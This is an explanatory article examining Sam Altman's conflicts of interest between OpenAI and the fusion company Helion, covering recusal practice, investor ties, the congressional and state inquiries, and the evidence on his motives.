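Several of OpenAI's most important people and backers also have an interest in Helion.

| Party | Interest in OpenAI | Interest in Helion |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director, with an indirect stake | Owns about a third; chair until March 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | President, with a stake of nearly $30 billion | Investor |
| SoftBank | Major investor and data center partner | Investor through its Vision Fund 2 |
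| Thrive Capital | Investor | Led the June 2026 round |
| Microsoft | One of the largest investors | Customer |

Brockman is Altman's top lieutenant, which makes him an obvious person to decide when Altman can't. Mathur names him as a backer of Helion, and a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026) says he also owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. But his stake in OpenAI is far larger. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, so he owns about 3.5% of it. He would gain from OpenAI overpaying Helion only if he owned more than about 3.5% of Helion, including his share through Altman's fund. OpenAI would have good reason to keep him out of the decision too, but his incentives are much less lopsided than Altman's.

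SoftBank's link is the most awkward. The Wall Street Journal reported that while SoftBank was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to back Helion too. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. The timing fits Helion's January 2025 round, when SoftBank's fund first appears among its investors. An investor trying to close such a large deal with OpenAI has a reason to please its chief executive, whatever the investor thinks of fusion. That doesn't prove SoftBank invested as a favor, and its fund put more money into Helion in June 2026, long after the OpenAI investment was settled.

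Thrive is a venture capital firm founded by Josh Kushner, whose brother Jared is President Trump's son-in-law. In August 2025, Thrive and SoftBank were in a group planning to buy about $6 billion of shares from OpenAI's employees (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). The lead investor in a funding round usually negotiates the price, so a firm with a large interest in OpenAI and close ties to Altman probably set the $15.5 billion valuation. Other investors paid the same price, including Lux Capital and Bill Ford, the executive chair of Ford Motor, so it was unlikely to be just a favor to Altman.

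Microsoft is Helion's customer, and none of these reports lists it as an investor. When Microsoft signed its contract with Helion in 2023, Altman was Helion's chairman and also ran OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. OpenAI wasn't a party to the contract, so its conflict-of-interest rules could have had little effect on it.

The agreements between OpenAI and Helion add to the problem. Helion has cited its contract with OpenAI when talking to potential investors, according to Business Today. An option to buy 50 GW makes Helion appear to have an enormous customer, which can raise its valuation and Altman's paper wealth before OpenAI has bought any electricity.

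### How recusal works, and what it leaves out

A director or executive with a personal interest in a deal normally discloses that interest and then recuses themselves, meaning they stay out of the decision. The directors with no interest in the deal then approve or reject it. American company law doesn't forbid such deals, because a company may have good reasons to trade with a business that one of its directors partly owns. It mainly requires that the people deciding know about the interest and don't share it.

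Altman says he consistently followed this practice with Helion. He testified that in 2024, when he ran OpenAI and chaired Helion, he didn't sign the agreement and was "recused from it on both sides". When Molo asked what the recusal covered, he answered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

That definition covers only the end of a deal. Altman also testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He later proposed the $500 million investment. OpenAI's board or its managers refused that proposal, but they were considering Helion because Altman had suggested it. He acknowledged in court that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, so he can hardly avoid affecting how much the company wants a supplier like Helion.

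Even after a recusal, employees still know who owns the other company. Some OpenAI staff also avoided an internal Slack channel about the Helion investment because they worried that their messages might end up in court. People who won't write down their doubts are less useful as a check on a bad deal. But the staff who reviewed the proposal raised doubts and OpenAI turned it down, which is the best evidence that its safeguards worked.

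Recusal has also meant different things in different deals. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to a $200 million data deal with Reddit, in which Altman then held a large stake, and he took part in the negotiations. He told the court that the board had asked him to because he knew the most about the dispute behind the deal, that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". The arrangement may have been sensible, but most people would not expect a recused executive to take part in negotiations. Readers told that Altman is recused from the Helion talks therefore need to know whether he can still take part in them.

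Leaving Helion's board removed one of Altman's two conflicts of interest. As chair, he had a duty to act in the interests of Helion and its shareholders, while as OpenAI's chief executive he had the same duty to OpenAI. He still owns his Helion shares, so his financial interest has not changed. He could remove that conflict by selling the shares or by giving control of them to a trustee who may sell without consulting him. A trust would do little good unless the trustee sold the shares, because Altman would know what was in it.

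### OpenAI's defense, and the inquiries

OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, has said that Altman was transparent about his investments. Some of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his startup holdings to see how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. After the board rehired him that month, its new members introduced stricter rules on conflicts of interest and an audit committee to review them. These rules may address the complaint, but OpenAI hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check whether they would have covered his early advocacy for Helion. Helion's spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and left Helion's board so that the two companies could explore partnerships.

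The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. Its Republican chairman, James Comer, said it was investigating whether nonprofits' money was helping to "artificially inflate valuations" of companies in which the nonprofits' executives had an interest. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the letter cites the proposed Helion investment as a reason for concern. The committee requested a briefing and all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 by 22 May. The letter makes no finding against Altman.

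Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sells shares to the public. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) explains that the states have an interest because their pension funds would be "forced buyers", as many hold funds that automatically buy the shares of large listed companies. The SEC declined to comment.

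Musk's lawsuit sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. The jury rejected it in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was mainly about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business, and Molo used Helion to support a broader argument that Altman had enriched himself. Altman's lawyers called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The verdict was a clear win for Altman, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI handled the Helion deals well. The most useful evidence from the trial on that question is the list of holdings and Altman's sworn account of what he did.

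OpenAI may make the next large disclosure. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that the company confidentially filed preliminary papers in June for a stock market listing. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expects the listing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has invested. OpenAI would have to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. American rules require a company to describe any transaction above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, so the published version should contain much more detail about the Helion agreements.

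### Self-interest or belief?

Altman's remark could be read suspiciously, as promotion of his own investments. When he told a large audience that the world needed nuclear power quickly, he chaired a fusion company that was short of money and had announced a record a week earlier. Investors who believe AI will need vast amounts of new electricity will pay more for companies that promise to supply it.

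The remark was unscripted, though, and a poor sales pitch for Altman's investments. He didn't mention Helion or fusion, and Helion, Oklo and Exowatt don't build wind turbines. Wind, solar and ordinary reactors would compete with Helion for customers. If the world built them "very quickly", there would be less demand for power from Helion, which is still building its first plant.

In the same interview, Altman dismissed the idea of putting data centers in orbit this decade. The previous summer, he had approached the rocket company Stoke Space, in which his family office had invested, about working with OpenAI on orbital data centers. Business Today reports that his dismissal surprised some people involved in the talks. He dismissed an idea that could have made his family money, but this is only weak evidence of candor, because the talks may already have ended and his rival Musk is the best-known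 advocate of data centers in space.

Altman may instead have invested in nuclear power because he already believed in it. His praise for nuclear energy in 2019 shows that he has held this view for years, but it can't show whether the belief or the investment came first, since he had already chaired Helion for about four years. His choice to recruit a fusion company into Y Combinator is better evidence, because he sought Helion out before he had much to gain from it. The size of his 2021 investment also supports this reading, since few people put $375 million into an unproven machine unless they think it has a real chance of working. In May 2023, he told an audience that it "should be excited" about Helion and connected the company with AI, according to Fortune (2023).

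Altman's beliefs explain his remark in New Delhi better than his financial interests do. But both could have played a part, because someone who invests out of conviction then has a financial reason to keep believing and to persuade others. This is also why conflict-of-interest rules don't depend on motive. The $500 million proposal deserves far more scrutiny than the remark, because it would have raised the value of Altman's stake by billions of dollars whether or not he thought it was good for OpenAI.

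Emails from early 2026 could help separate the two motives by showing whether Altman proposed the investment before he flew to India, and whether anyone at OpenAI or Helion had discussed what he should say about energy. If he sold his Helion shares and kept calling for nuclear power, self-interest would explain much less. Statements against his financial interest are also informative. In October 2025 he told Tyler Cowen that natural gas was the most likely short-term answer, which did not favor Helion or Oklo.

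OpenAI's treatment of Helion's competitors would be the best evidence of whether Altman's stake influenced its choice. Google has agreed to buy 200 MW from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is developing a tokamak. A buyer who believed in fusion but had no stake in any one company would probably ask several for offers, and might sign options with more than one in case Helion's design fails. If OpenAI's records show that it did this and that Helion offered the best terms, the choice would look much like Google's. If it seriously considered only Helion among fusion companies, Altman's stake would be a likely reason.
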